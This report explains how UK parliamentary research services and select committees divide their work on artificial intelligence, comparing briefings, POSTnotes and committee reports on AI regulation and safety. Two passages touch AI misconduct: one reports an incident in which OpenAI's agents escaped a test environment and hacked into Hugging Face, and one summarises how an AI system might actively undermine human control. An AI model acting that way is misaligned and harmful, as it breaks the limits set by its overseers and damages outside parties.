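# How the House of Commons Library, POST, the House of Lords Library and select committees divide their work on artificial intelligence

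## The four bodies and what each produces

Members of the UK Parliament's two Houses, the elected House of Commons and the mostly appointed House of Lords, must debate and scrutinise policy on far more subjects than any of them can know well. Four kinds of body inside Parliament inform them about artificial intelligence (AI), as on most subjects. The House of Commons Library, the House of Lords Library and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) are research services staffed by impartial officials. A select committee is a cross-party group of members who take evidence on a subject and publish a report with recommendations to the government.

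Which source to use on AI regulation depends on what the reader needs. Rough's *AI regulation in the UK* (2026), a Commons Library briefing, is the place to start on the law and government policy. POST is usually better for research on a technology whose effects are still in dispute. The Lords Library is the source for somebody preparing for a bill or debate in the Lords. Select committee reports argue for what the government ought to do, which none of the research services will do. UK Parliament has a shared entry page for the work of both Libraries and POST, and anyone can read their publications free of charge.

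### The House of Commons Library

The Commons Library works for MPs of all parties and their staff. Its Director of Research, Dickson (2025), writes in *The work of Research* that it has about 100 research staff in eight subject teams, answers more than 20,000 requests a year and produces about 50 new or updated publications a month.

The House of Commons Library's main product is the research briefing, an impartial paper on a policy, a bill or a subject of debate. Under the Library's *Editorial policy*, staff aim to publish one on every major government bill, and on the "top private members' bills", in time for second reading in the Commons. Private members' bills are introduced by MPs or peers who are not ministers, and second reading is the first full debate on a bill's principles. According to UK Parliament's *Briefing papers*, the Library also briefs on bills after committee stage, when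 members examine the text in detail.

Many briefings are not about a bill. Staff choose the subjects of these by watching parliamentary business, MPs' questions, new data and changes in policy. Examples include Rough's paper on regulation and Rough's companion paper, *AI safety* (2026), which covers risks and how governments handle them.

The Library may produce a debate pack for a scheduled debate in the main chamber or in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. According to w4mp's guide for MPs' staff, *Research briefings, Insights, Debate Packs and more*, a pack contains background information, parliamentary and press material, and further reading. The Library's Insights are short articles on current topics. It also publishes datasets and short explainers for staff who handle constituents' problems.

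### POST

POST is much smaller and slower. A group of parliamentarians created it in 1989, after members had pressed for decades for more research capacity. It has 13 permanent staff, according to *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026). Eight work on research and three on what POST calls knowledge exchange, which means putting Parliament in touch with academics. Bennett, who heads the office, estimates that it can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year.

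Eight researchers can manage that many because PhD students help them. About 30 students a year come to POST as fellows, each for about three months and on outside funding. Most major projects have a fellow who does much of the research and drafting, and other fellows go to library and committee teams. POST also arranges for established academics to work in Parliament, including eight Thematic Research Leads, one of whom covers AI. The leads spend three days a week in Parliament and keep their university posts.

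POST is part of the Commons Research and Information Team, alongside the Commons Library, and POST's head sits on the team's management board. But POST serves both Houses. Its advisory board consists of MPs and peers, in proportion to party strength, and experts nominated by the national academies. The board meets about four times a year to discuss which topics POST should cover.

POST's best-known product is the POSTnote, a peer-reviewed summary of research evidence set in its policy context. Bennett gives a limit of 3,600 words, excluding the summary, headings, tables and charts, so the w4mp guide's description of POSTnotes as four pages long is out of date. A POSTbrief gives background on a subject, often in response to current affairs or a committee's work. A Rapid response is a shorter paper that POST produces within weeks of an important research development, using parts of the POSTnote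 method. POST staff also write Rapid Evidence Assessments with university researchers after a comprehensive search of academic databases.

POST's 30 briefings a year cannot fairly be compared with the Commons Library's 50 publications a month, because many of the Library's are updates of existing papers and a POST briefing typically takes three to six months. Unlike the Library, POST does not normally revise its briefings, so on a subject that changes as fast as AI, a reader should check the date on a POSTnote before relying on its account of policy.

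Sources differ on whom POST mainly serves. POST's *Editorial policy* says that it "primarily supports the select committees of both Houses", while Bennett defines the primary customers as members of both Houses, their staff and parliamentary teams, which includes every backbencher. POST's *What we do* is closer to Bennett's definition, which seems the better guide to practice because any of these customers can suggest a topic or ask about a recent briefing. Committees are still a key user. Before POST takes on a topic, its staff consult Parliament's other research teams to avoid duplication and to ask whether the work would be of wider use, for instance in committee scrutiny. A topic that interests only one MP therefore probably has a weak case.

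### The House of Lords Library

The Lords Library dates from 1826 and serves peers and their personal staff. According to its *Research Briefings*, it publishes on "every major item of business in the House of Lords" and on topical subjects. It is also the place to find research on the House's history, membership and constitutional change.

On paper, this is a broader promise than the Commons Library's, which, among private members' bills, covers only the "top" ones. The difference matters for AI because Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a private member's bill that began in the Lords.

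The Lords Library's longer papers are research briefings, like the Commons Library's. Its other main product is In Focus, an article on a current subject, often written for a scheduled Lords debate. In late 2026 its In Focus articles included one on whether AI is weakening the value of a university degree and several that summarised a Lords committee's report and the government's reply. The archive also contains papers labelled "Lords Library notes" and "Lords Briefing packs", which remain in UK Parliament's list of publication types.

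The Lords Library reports "thousands" of enquiries a year, which is too vague to compare with the Commons figure. Publication counts allow a rough comparison. UK Parliament's *All publications*, a running feed of all three services' output, held 347 items on 4 December 2026. UK Parliament's *House of Commons* counts 274 of them from the Commons Library, which leaves 73 for the Lords Library and POST together.

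### Select committees

Select committee members do the work themselves, supported by a clerk and staff. Most Commons committees shadow a government department. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, eleven MPs from three parties whom the Commons appoints to examine the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name. Other committees cover subjects that span several departments, and a few have members from both Houses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers. Committees can question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and require people to submit written evidence and documents. The Joint Committee appointed Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, as a specialist adviser for its AI inquiry.

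Committees produce reports based on written and oral evidence. The human rights committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. Lords committees alone heard 700 witnesses and published 41 reports in the 2024-25 financial year, according to wired-gov's *Review of House of Lords committee activity 2024-25* (2025).

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which ran the AI governance inquiry of 2022 to 2024, no longer leads committee work on AI. In July 2026 the incoming Burnham government announced that it would abolish the matching department. The committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the Cabinet Office, the enlarged business department and the culture department as taking over the department's work. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the committee would go back to being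 the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science, and the business committee would shadow the enlarged department.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, is the first report in the business committee's long-term inquiry into AI. However, part of the AI minister's job lies outside the department that the committee was set up to watch. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that the minister now holds a joint post in the business department and the Cabinet Office.

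### Briefing and recommending

The research services describe evidence and positions, while committees reach conclusions and make recommendations to the government. Three documents from autumn 2026 illustrate the difference because they draw on nearly the same facts.

In the *AI safety* briefing, Rough records that Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and that the government has not introduced such legislation. Ministers did take powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, but had not used them when Rough wrote. Rough leaves readers to decide whether ministers should have done more. The human rights committee, by contrast, found the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and told the government to bring in a dedicated AI bill and set up a new regulator. The business committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework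 for AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and made recommendations on each.

POST, like Rough, reports other people's views without endorsing them. Its briefing on AI policy says that "some stakeholders" see a possible need for further action, including bans on certain AI applications. The human rights committee itself says the government should ban the most dangerous uses. Because the two proposals are so similar, it is easy to misread POST as calling for a ban.

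Staff at the research services still exercise judgement. Authors and their managers decide what to include in a briefing, and the POSTnote template has an optional table of "policy considerations", meaning factors a member may wish to weigh. A briefing can steer a reader's attention, but its authors will not say which policy they favour.

Committees can only make recommendations. The government has to respond to a report, usually within two months, but it can reject what the report recommends. When a Lords committee made 17 recommendations on drought in May 2026, ministers accepted 11, partly accepted four and rejected two. Replies can also be late. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, said in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) that the government had missed the recommended response time for 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024.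 That count leaves out three committees whose reports usually follow the timetable of bills. A committee report is therefore good evidence of what its members concluded, but not of what the government will do.

### Asking a question

Much of the Libraries' work never appears in public. MPs can ask the Commons Library to check a claim about AI, or to help them develop a policy or answer a constituent, and they get a confidential reply. The House of Commons Library's *Our values* describes these answers as tailored to the member. Demand jumps when new members arrive. Dickson counts 3,715 requests in the first 100 days after the 2024 election. The Lords Library offers an equivalent service to peers and their staff, handling requests that range from a book to a bespoke briefing on a complex policy.

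POST's service is also confidential but narrower. Its staff answer questions about recent POST publications, such as what evidence they gathered or who contributed. Committee teams use this to scope a possible inquiry or find witnesses. Questions that go beyond a recent briefing normally go to the Libraries. Bennett says this is because a team of 13 cannot maintain the range of knowledge a general service needs, and because the Libraries already provide one. If the relevant library has no capacity, POST may offer to put the member in touch with an outside expert, or suggest a major research project, which would have to compete with other proposals and take months.

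This service is not open to the public. Lords Library staff cannot advise members of the public on their briefings, and Commons Library and POST staff will correct factual errors but do not promise to discuss their work. People with something to contribute do better to answer a committee's call for evidence or one of POST's public calls for contributors.

| Task | Body | Product | Usual trigger | Recommends? |
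|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the current law and policy on AI | Commons Library | Research briefing | Policy change, new issue or MPs' questions | No |
| Prepare for a bill in the Commons | Commons Library | Research briefing | Second reading; end of committee stage | No |
| Prepare for a debate in the Commons | Commons Library | Debate pack | Scheduled debate | No |
| Catch up on a topical event | Commons Library | Insight | The event itself | No |
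| Understand emerging or complex research | POST | POSTnote | Suggestion from a member, a parliamentary team, POST staff or the board | No |
| Get research background sooner | POST | POSTbrief or Rapid response | Current affairs, committee work or a research development | No |
| Prepare for a bill or debate in the Lords | Lords Library | Research briefing or In Focus | Lords business | No |
| Get a private answer to a general question | Commons Library for MPs, Lords Library for peers | Confidential reply | Member's request | No |
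| Follow up a recent POST briefing | POST | Confidential reply | Question from a member, their staff or a committee team | No |
| Find proposals for government action | Select committee | Committee report | Inquiry | Yes, and the government must respond |

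## Explaining AI to members: Commons Library briefings and POSTnotes

The Commons Library and POST both publish explanations of AI, and they sometimes cover the same ground, but they produce them very differently.

### How POST makes a POSTnote

Every suggestion for a POSTnote goes onto a longlist, and POST consults the other research teams in Parliament about it. Library and committee staff can then say if a similar paper already exists or is being written.

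POST staff then rank the suggestions by four criteria, which Bennett sets out: whether the paper would help members to scrutinise, represent and legislate; whether it is timely, ideally arriving before some important development; whether POST's way of working would add value, for example because the topic is complex; and whether the libraries have published similar research or plan to. The consultation has already raised the last point, so proposals are in effect checked for duplication twice. But duplication is only one of the four criteria, so POST can still take on a subject that the Library has covered if it has something to add.

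The board discusses the shortlist, and POST announces the agreed projects on its website soon afterwards. It then opens a public call for contributors, which its Knowledge Exchange Unit sends to every higher education institution in the UK. For six to eight weeks, people can describe their expertise and submit information through an online form with strict word limits.

The project takes 13 weeks, the same as a PhD fellow's placement. In the first three weeks, the fellow and a supervisor settle the scope and review the literature. They discuss the scope with Library or committee colleagues who follow the subject, and sometimes with the member who suggested it. The literature review is deliberately partial. According to Bennett, it is meant to give the fellow a basic understanding of the topic, some broad themes and a list of people to interview. A POSTnote on AI is therefore not a systematic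 review, and it may omit a study simply because nobody came across it.

A fellow conducts at most 15 interviews, in weeks two to five. Interviewees include academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants, parliamentarians and any parliamentary research staff POST has not yet consulted. If 15 interviews are too few, POST holds roundtables with people from similar organisations instead.

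The first draft of a POSTnote is due by week eight. POST's template sets aside 600 of the 3,600 words for government and opposition policy. If a Library briefing already covers the policy, the fellow can move a little of this material into the background section and drop the rest, which leaves more room for research evidence. A POSTnote can therefore be thin on policy because the Library's paper is thorough, and a reader who opens only the POSTnote will not see why.

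Review has three stages. First, two parliamentary research colleagues, who may come from POST, a library or a committee team, check the draft for impartiality and accessibility. By week ten, the draft goes to outside reviewers, who have ten working days to comment. These reviewers include the board, any contributor named in the draft, the relevant government department or regulator, and contributors with differing perspectives. POST asks them to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus, which should make it harder for a department to lobby for a more favourable paper. In week 13, the head of POST and a professional editor go through the text. POST then publishes it online, puts printed copies in both Houses' libraries and sends it to whoever asked for the research.

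If the call for contributors closes before the fellow starts, the whole process takes 19 to 21 weeks from the announcement, during which AI can change considerably.

### How the Commons Library works

The Commons Library has a lighter process, and its editorial policy does not include a call for contributors, an advisory board or outside review. Staff peer-review each briefing, and its authors and the Director of Research decide when to update it, which they do "frequently".

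The date at the top of a Library briefing is the date of its last significant amendment, which may not have affected the paragraph the reader cares about. Correcting typing errors or repairing links does not change the date. Rough's *AI safety* briefing, for instance, is dated 12 October 2026, although the Library's page for it was last modified two days later. POST may consider updating a paper when it has the resources, but this is the exception, so the date on a POSTnote is usually when research for it stopped.

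The parliamentary timetable determines when debate packs are published. UK Parliament dates the Library's paper on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to 26 October 2026, three days before the debate. Its paper on digital exclusion appeared on 25 November for a debate on 2 December. The pack for the AI safety debate of 10 December 2025 seems to have come out the day before. That schedule leaves no time to interview 15 people, and an MP preparing a speech mostly needs recent events and statements in one place. A year later, a pack is mainly useful as a record of the information MPs had for the debate.

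These papers have become harder to distinguish from the House of Commons Library's subject briefings. The two from autumn 2026 have "CBP" numbers, as the briefings do, and the Library lists both kinds together on its technology page. The quickest way to identify one of these papers is to look for a debate date in the summary.

### An example: how is AI regulated in the UK?

POST answered this question in POSTnote 708, from January 2024, and the Commons Library did so in Rough's *AI regulation in the UK*. One version of Rough's paper is dated 31 March 2026, but UK Parliament lists a newer one from 14 October, which is the one to use now.

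| | POSTnote 708 | *AI regulation in the UK* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | 31 March 2026, with a newer version from 14 October 2026 |
| Written by | POST, with 19 named contributors, a Jisc centre and the POST board | Rough, a Library researcher |
| Main sources | Literature and interviews | Published policy, law and commentary |
| Policy covered | The Sunak government's approach of March 2023 | Conservative governments from 2021, Labour since 2024, and European law and treaties |
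| Updated? | Not normally | Yes |
| Best use now | The state of the argument in early 2024 | The current position |

The range of contributors is a strength of the POSTnote. Six of the 19 people came from universities and three from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Others came from the Trades Union Congress, the civil liberties group Liberty and the Mozilla Foundation. Two came from Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, the only large AI developers on the list. The contributors also included a centre for AI in education at Jisc, which provides digital services to colleges and universities. Members of the board and eight of the named people reviewed the draft.

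No government department or regulator appears on the list, although POST's method calls for one of them to review a draft. One may still have reviewed it, because POST names contributors only with their permission. The list of 19 contributors is consistent with the limit of 15 interviews, since it can include people who only reviewed the paper or sent in information.

POST drew on these contributors to describe a dispute over how to regulate AI. Under the Sunak government's "pro-innovation" approach, existing regulators were to apply principles such as safety, transparency and fairness within their own fields. POST reported concerns that the regulators lacked the staff, expertise and money to do this. Some stakeholders wanted compulsory impact assessments, or a right to have a human intervene when someone challenges an AI decision.

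Rough gives much more space to government policy than to the debate about it. In the March 2026 version, about two pages cover the Conservative governments, two cover Labour's position on regulation and six cover its wider AI policy. Stakeholder commentary takes up about one page, although a reading list at the end points to more. Rough also explains which regulators have a role beyond a single sector, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which publishes guidance on AI and data protection.

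The briefing's opening definition of AI is almost word for word the one in *Artificial intelligence* (August 2024), a Library reading list. Library staff seem to have revised that list of links into an explanatory paper over two years. POST would normally have to begin a new project to do the same.

Both papers say that the UK has no general AI law, and that existing law and regulators cover AI according to how people use it. That is still true, so a reader who checks it may wrongly trust the rest of the older paper, POSTnote 708. The POSTnote describes the plans of a government that lost office in July 2024. It predates Labour's promise of binding rules for the most powerful models and the powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On data protection, it describes legislation that the Sunak government had brought forward. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's update,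 noted in February 2026 that provisions on automated decisions in a later law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, were in force. Anyone using the POSTnote to find out how to challenge an automated decision would need to check that Act first.

POST's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an explainer published as POSTbrief 57, does warn in its small print that briefings "are not necessarily updated to reflect subsequent changes". A prominent notice on papers about fast-moving policy, with a link to the current Library briefing, would help readers more.

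The Library's papers also go out of date, though more slowly than POSTnotes. The March version of Rough's briefing predates the Burnham government's decision to abolish the technology department, so a saved copy can be as misleading as an old POSTnote.

### The spread of AI subjects

Rough's separate briefing on AI safety starts by explaining what the term means and notes that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Some researchers concentrate on making a system reliable and secure before its release, while others argue that safety also depends on where and how people use it. The risks it covers include biased training data, which could make a diagnostic tool less effective for minority ethnic patients, cybercrime, engineered viruses and the possible loss of control over a superintelligent system.

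Frequent publication lets the Library cover recent events quickly. The briefing's section on governance describes the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. It also covers an incident from summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. The government responded by announcing a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. The Library had published all this by mid-October, when a POSTnote announced in August would still have been in preparation.

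Other Library briefings cover narrower areas of policy. Osborne Clarke's February update mentions one on labelling AI-generated content. Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government?* describes another on the applications that central departments use or are trying out. The Library's briefing on data centres, last published on 23 November 2026, covers their economic impact, energy and water use, planning and cyber resilience.

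POST's AI papers tend to cover how well a technology works or how it affects people. POSTnote 757 is about AI and employment. In June 2026 POST published a paper on AI for cyber resilience, and in July one on facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from an image. The July paper covers the software's accuracy and the legal and ethical problems it raises for uses such as asylum services and access to pornography. UK Parliament's *POST* feed of publications lists three more from August, on screen and AI use by children, AI and learning in schools, and digital sovereignty. The last is closer to the subjects the Library usually covers.

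The June and July papers are both Rapid responses, as were nine of the 15 papers that POST published between 11 May and 16 July 2026. This format is shorter, so neither paper necessarily rests on a public call, a dozen interviews and a departmental review.

The Commons Library and POST overlap most clearly in explaining the basics. POSTbrief 57 and the first chapter of Rough's regulation briefing both introduce AI to members who know little about it. Rough's is now the better starting point, if only because it explains agentic AI (systems that make decisions and act on their own). The House of Lords Library (2023) also drew on the Commons Library's definitions for a briefing of its own. Regulation is the other large overlap, as the two papers above show.

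On cyber security, the services mostly cover related but different topics. Rough describes how AI can make attacks easier, while POST's paper is about using AI to withstand them. On data centres, the Library covers law and policy as well as electricity and water consumption, which POST could just as easily have covered. Consultation between teams can prevent two papers on the same question in the same year, but it can do little to stop introductions to AI from accumulating, because each paper needs some explanation of its own and POST leaves its old papers online.

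### Do members use them?

Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST research between January and July 2025. One was a Lords committee's report on AI and creative technology companies. Bennett argues that the total understates use of the research, because a debate counts once even if several members cite POST, as three did in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Members also use research without naming it, and private meetings leave no citation.

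These points are fair, but the figure covers every subject, not only AI, and Bennett does not divide it between the three kinds of document. A citation in a library briefing shows that one research service found another's work useful, which is good evidence of cooperation but very weak evidence that an MP read the work. A member who cites a POSTnote may also have formed a view before reading it.

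In the AI safety debate of December 2025, an MP used figures from a Library briefing to argue for regulating AI soon. According to Westminster Brief, the MP said the briefing had found that data centres consume 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and that the sector's consumption would probably rise fourfold by 2030. The argument for regulation was the MP's own. The Library has since revised its data centre briefing, so anyone who follows up the speech should check which version they are reading. Library figures often come from other bodies, so it is worth finding the original source before quoting them.

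PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, also briefed MPs for that debate. The opening speaker thanked two people from the group and urged all MPs to read its briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Unlike the Library's paper, PauseAI's briefing promoted a policy.

### AI tools, shared experts and faster evidence

The Library and POST publish the same statement on their own use of AI. They say that people research, draft and review all their work, and that staff sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility. Human authors and editors decide what to include, and both services accept full responsibility for what they publish.

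Bennett describes POST's use of AI in more detail. POST uses automatic transcription and AI summaries for online interviews. It has also experimented with AI to review interview notes and summarise larger briefings, and it used an AI tool to process submissions from hundreds of experts for a 2024 exercise on future policy issues. None of this contradicts the statement, but busy members often read only a briefing's summary, so an error there would matter more than one deep in the text. Because the statement is general, readers cannot use it to find out whether staff used AI on a particular paper.

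The services also share experts. POST runs the Thematic Research Lead scheme with UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body. The leads, including the one for AI, help parliamentary teams with complex enquiries from members, draft briefings on legislation and train staff. Much of this is library work, so an MP who asks the Commons Library a hard technical question may get help from an academic whom POST brought in, without contacting POST.

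A joint project between POST and the Library aims to provide research evidence faster, through short summaries written with outside experts. Bennett says it will test whether a standard method can meet POST's quality standards quickly and without extra resources overall. For AI, the summaries could fill the gap between a debate pack assembled in days and a POSTnote that takes months. The Rapid Evidence Assessments, which POST's website still labels a "Pilot", appear to be the result of this project. Because the outside experts have other jobs, the speed will depend partly on their availability.

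## Preparing peers for AI bills and debates: the Lords Library

The Lords Library's writing on AI depends heavily on the House's timetable. The Library keeps a list of forthcoming business, with the briefing for each item beside it. On 4 December 2026, all nine bills listed for second reading between 2 December and 8 January had either a briefing or a date by which one would appear. It does much the same for debates and for questions for short debate, in which one peer puts a question to the government and others speak briefly before a minister replies. Four of these questions were due on 7 January, and the Library had already promised papers on all four, although the House would not draw their subjects until 9 December.

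The list also includes a debate on 17 December about members of the public using AI agents, and whether this will increase contact with public authorities. The Library promised a briefing by 15 December. Whoever secured the debate, rather than the Library, chose this specific angle on AI. The Lords Library's AI papers are therefore not a survey of the subject, and a topic that no peer raises may not get a paper.

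The timetable leaves other gaps. A bill's later stages usually come with the same briefing as its second reading. The listed briefing for the Railways Bill's third reading on 14 December dates from 22 June, so it cannot cover changes that peers have made since. Most draft regulations get no published briefing. None of the 16 draft regulations, orders and codes on the list has one, though members can ask the Library for private research. An exception came earlier in 2026, when the Library published a briefing on chemicals regulations that faced a "fatal motion", an attempt to reject them outright.

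This could soon matter for AI because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations. If ministers use these powers, peers may have to approve important rules on AI safety without a published Library briefing.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. The Sunak government was then relying on existing regulators to apply a set of principles that had no legal force. The text, which is available as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses, of which the first six contain the policy:

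- Clause 1 would have made the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, set up an AI Authority. Its job would have been to find gaps between regulators' responsibilities, keep their approaches consistent, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors.
- Clause 2 listed principles for the Authority to take into account, including safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Any burden on business had to be proportionate to the benefits.
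- Clause 3 provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers, on a small scale and with safeguards.
- Clause 4 would have required every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use.
- Clause 5 would have made anyone training AI give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and an assurance that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have had to label products and services involving AI, and businesses would have had to accept outside audits.
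- Clause 6 would have required a long-term programme of public engagement.

Holmes presented this as a modest scheme. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, he told peers that the Authority would not be "a do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and that many of the principles came from the government's own White Paper. On copyright, he said that creative workers wanted AI developers to use their work in a "consented, negotiated, paid-for manner", but clause 5 was softer and allowed regulations to treat consent as given unless the owner had opted out.

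The bill left much of the detail to regulations, which ministers could have used to change the Authority's functions, dissolve it or create new offences and fines. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines whether bills give ministers too much power to make law. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), a list of papers on the bill, dates the committee's report to 15 December 2023, three months before the Library's briefing. The committee can tell the House that a power goes too far, which the Library will not do, so a peer deciding whether to support a bill like this one needs both the committee's report and the Library's briefing.

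### The briefing in the debate

The Library published its briefing on 18 March 2024, almost four months after the bill's introduction and four days before second reading. This was early enough for peers preparing speeches, but too late to be much help to anyone who wanted to influence them beforehand.

Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats, praised the "excellent" Library guide and, according to Hansard, said it "warns us" that the bill "would represent a departure from the UK government's current approach". The quoted words accurately describe the bill rather than warn against it, since the government was using existing regulators and the bill would have added a central body. A peer who opposed the bill could have quoted the same sentence. Clement-Jones thought the government's approach timid and concluded that a departure from it would be a step in the right direction.

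To support an alternative policy, Clement-Jones cited the interim report of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. That policy combined cross-sector regulation with specific rules for sectors such as financial services. The Library's paper had described where the bill stood in relation to government policy, whereas the committee's report provided a recommendation to adopt.

It is still only one speech, and Holmes thanked all the organisations that had sent briefings. Both peers also cited the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Library's paper probably did not change many minds, since there was little opposition to begin with. *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports support from more than 20 peers across party lines, although Baroness Stowell had objections and Lord Clement-Jones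 doubted that the government would adopt the bill.

### How the bill fell, and what happened to the second one

No peer put down an amendment, so on 24 April 2024 the House agreed to skip committee stage. At third reading on 10 May, Lord Leong, speaking for Labour, welcomed the bill's principles and said a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation".

Holmes later wrote in Computer Weekly that the bill had passed all its Lords stages and was ready for the Commons when the Prime Minister called a general election. *The future of UK AI regulation*, an update from the law firm Kennedys, confirms that the bill fell when Parliament dissolved on 30 May. It therefore never reached second reading in the Commons, when the Commons Library might have written its own briefing.

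Holmes introduced a second bill with the same title on 4 March 2025. The only paper officially listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) is the bill itself, and RPC's *Part 1*, a law firm's guide to UK AI regulation, says that the bill did not get beyond first reading. The lack of a Library briefing is unsurprising, because there was no second reading to prepare for. The 2024 briefing is useful background for research on the second bill, but the "current approach" in the sentence that Clement-Jones quoted was the Sunak government's.

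One part of Holmes's plan has since entered government policy in another form. RPC notes that the King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to relax existing rules temporarily so that firms can test new products.

### The paper on cross-sector legislation

Holmes brought the subject back to the Lords with a question instead. On 4 June 2026 peers spent about an hour discussing whether the government saw a case for "a cross-sector AI regulation bill". The Library published an In Focus article for this discussion, *AI regulation in the UK: Debate on the need for cross-sector legislation*, although it had not produced a paper on the idea for Holmes's bill. The article's title does not name the bill, so a reader who searches only for the bill could easily miss the article.

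According to the Library's summary, the government once planned an AI bill but "has since opted for a more targeted approach". Supporters of cross-sector legislation think it is needed to address a wide range of current and future risks, while critics fear that the burden on business could stifle innovation.

The article shares its main title with Rough's Commons Library briefing, but it is about one disputed proposal, while Rough's briefing is mostly an account of law and government policy. A peer writing a speech for or against a general AI law would do well to begin with the Lords article, then check the legal position in the 14 October version of Rough's briefing, which is four months newer.

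Peers' views varied more than the labels "supporters" and "critics" might suggest. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Harper wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles, but opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton also opposed a cross-sector regulator, arguing that red tape would favour large companies. Baroness Harding preferred a commission like the Warnock committee, which considered human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body.

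None of the first ten speakers named the Library's article. Lord McNally mentioned briefings, but said they came from the tech sector on one side and mainly from the creative industries and religious leaders on the other. Lord Watson quoted a remark by the head of MI5 that also appears in the Library's January 2026 article on autonomous AI, though he could have found it in many other places.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the chair, Alex Sobel, said in September that the committee's proposed AI regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". This goes further than Holmes's AI Authority, whose listed functions were mainly to coordinate, monitor and advise. A peer quoting the committee in support of Holmes's original scheme would need to distinguish between the two proposals.

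### Tracing the sources of the autonomous AI paper

The Lords Library's *Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems* is the clearest example of the research services using one another's work. It was the briefing for Lord Fairfax of Cameron's question on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". Fairfax opened the debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). The briefing is much more cautious, describing loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and reporting disagreement over when, "if ever", it will become significant.

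The article explains that people could lose control of AI passively, by trusting automated decisions too much or failing to oversee them, or actively, if an AI system worked to undermine control. A system might do this because somebody designed it to, or because its goals conflict with what its developers intended.

The first two of the article's 44 footnotes cite POST's 2023 explainer, one for the definition of AI and the other on autonomous systems. A reading list at the end refers peers to POST's AI glossary, the Commons Library's AI reading list and the Commons Library's pack for the December 2025 debate on AI safety.

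The most useful parliamentary source may be the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose questioning gave the Library more to report. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told the committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large bill. The Library's June paper on cross-sector legislation confirms that this was a better guide to what ministers would do than the older promises in the article.

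The article is weaker on opposition to new rules. It lists recommendations from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the campaign group ControlAI, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for AI Safety, all of which want more action on the risk. Elsewhere it mentions the government's worry about stifling innovation, but it includes no organisation's case against new rules. That is understandable in a paper about what is being done to control AI, but a peer who wanted to reply to Fairfax would have needed other sources.

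The January 2026 article refers readers to an older Lords Library paper, *Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation*, for more on AI's risks. The Library published it on 18 July 2023, six days before a debate that Lord Ravensdale had secured. The Lords Library acknowledges that the paper's explanations of narrow AI, artificial general intelligence, machine learning and deep learning come from the Commons Library, which had drawn on research from Stanford University and elsewhere.

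| Lords Library paper | Written for | Parliamentary sources include |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation* | Debate, 24 July 2023 | Commons Library definitions; reports by a Commons and a Lords committee |
| *Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems* | Question, 8 January 2026 | POST's explainer and glossary; two Commons Library papers; evidence to a Commons committee; a Lords committee report |
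| *Artificial intelligence: Impact on human relationships and society* | Debate, 5 June 2026 | One POST paper; a Lords committee report and the government's response |

### Several papers, one source

This borrowing saves time and helps the services use terms consistently. It also means that two papers may agree because one repeats the other or because both rely on the same source. For example, the Commons and Lords Library papers of 2023 give the same definition of artificial general intelligence, but neither independently confirms the other.

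This does little harm for definitions. It also matters little that POST and both Libraries have written that the UK has no dedicated AI law, since anyone can check that against the statute book. Claims about risk are harder to check. Of the 18 footnotes in the January article's section on the nature and likelihood of loss of control, ten cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned that report, so it is a sensible source and carries more weight than one researcher's opinion. But because the article draws on the report, a peer who reads both has not found independent support for the article's account.

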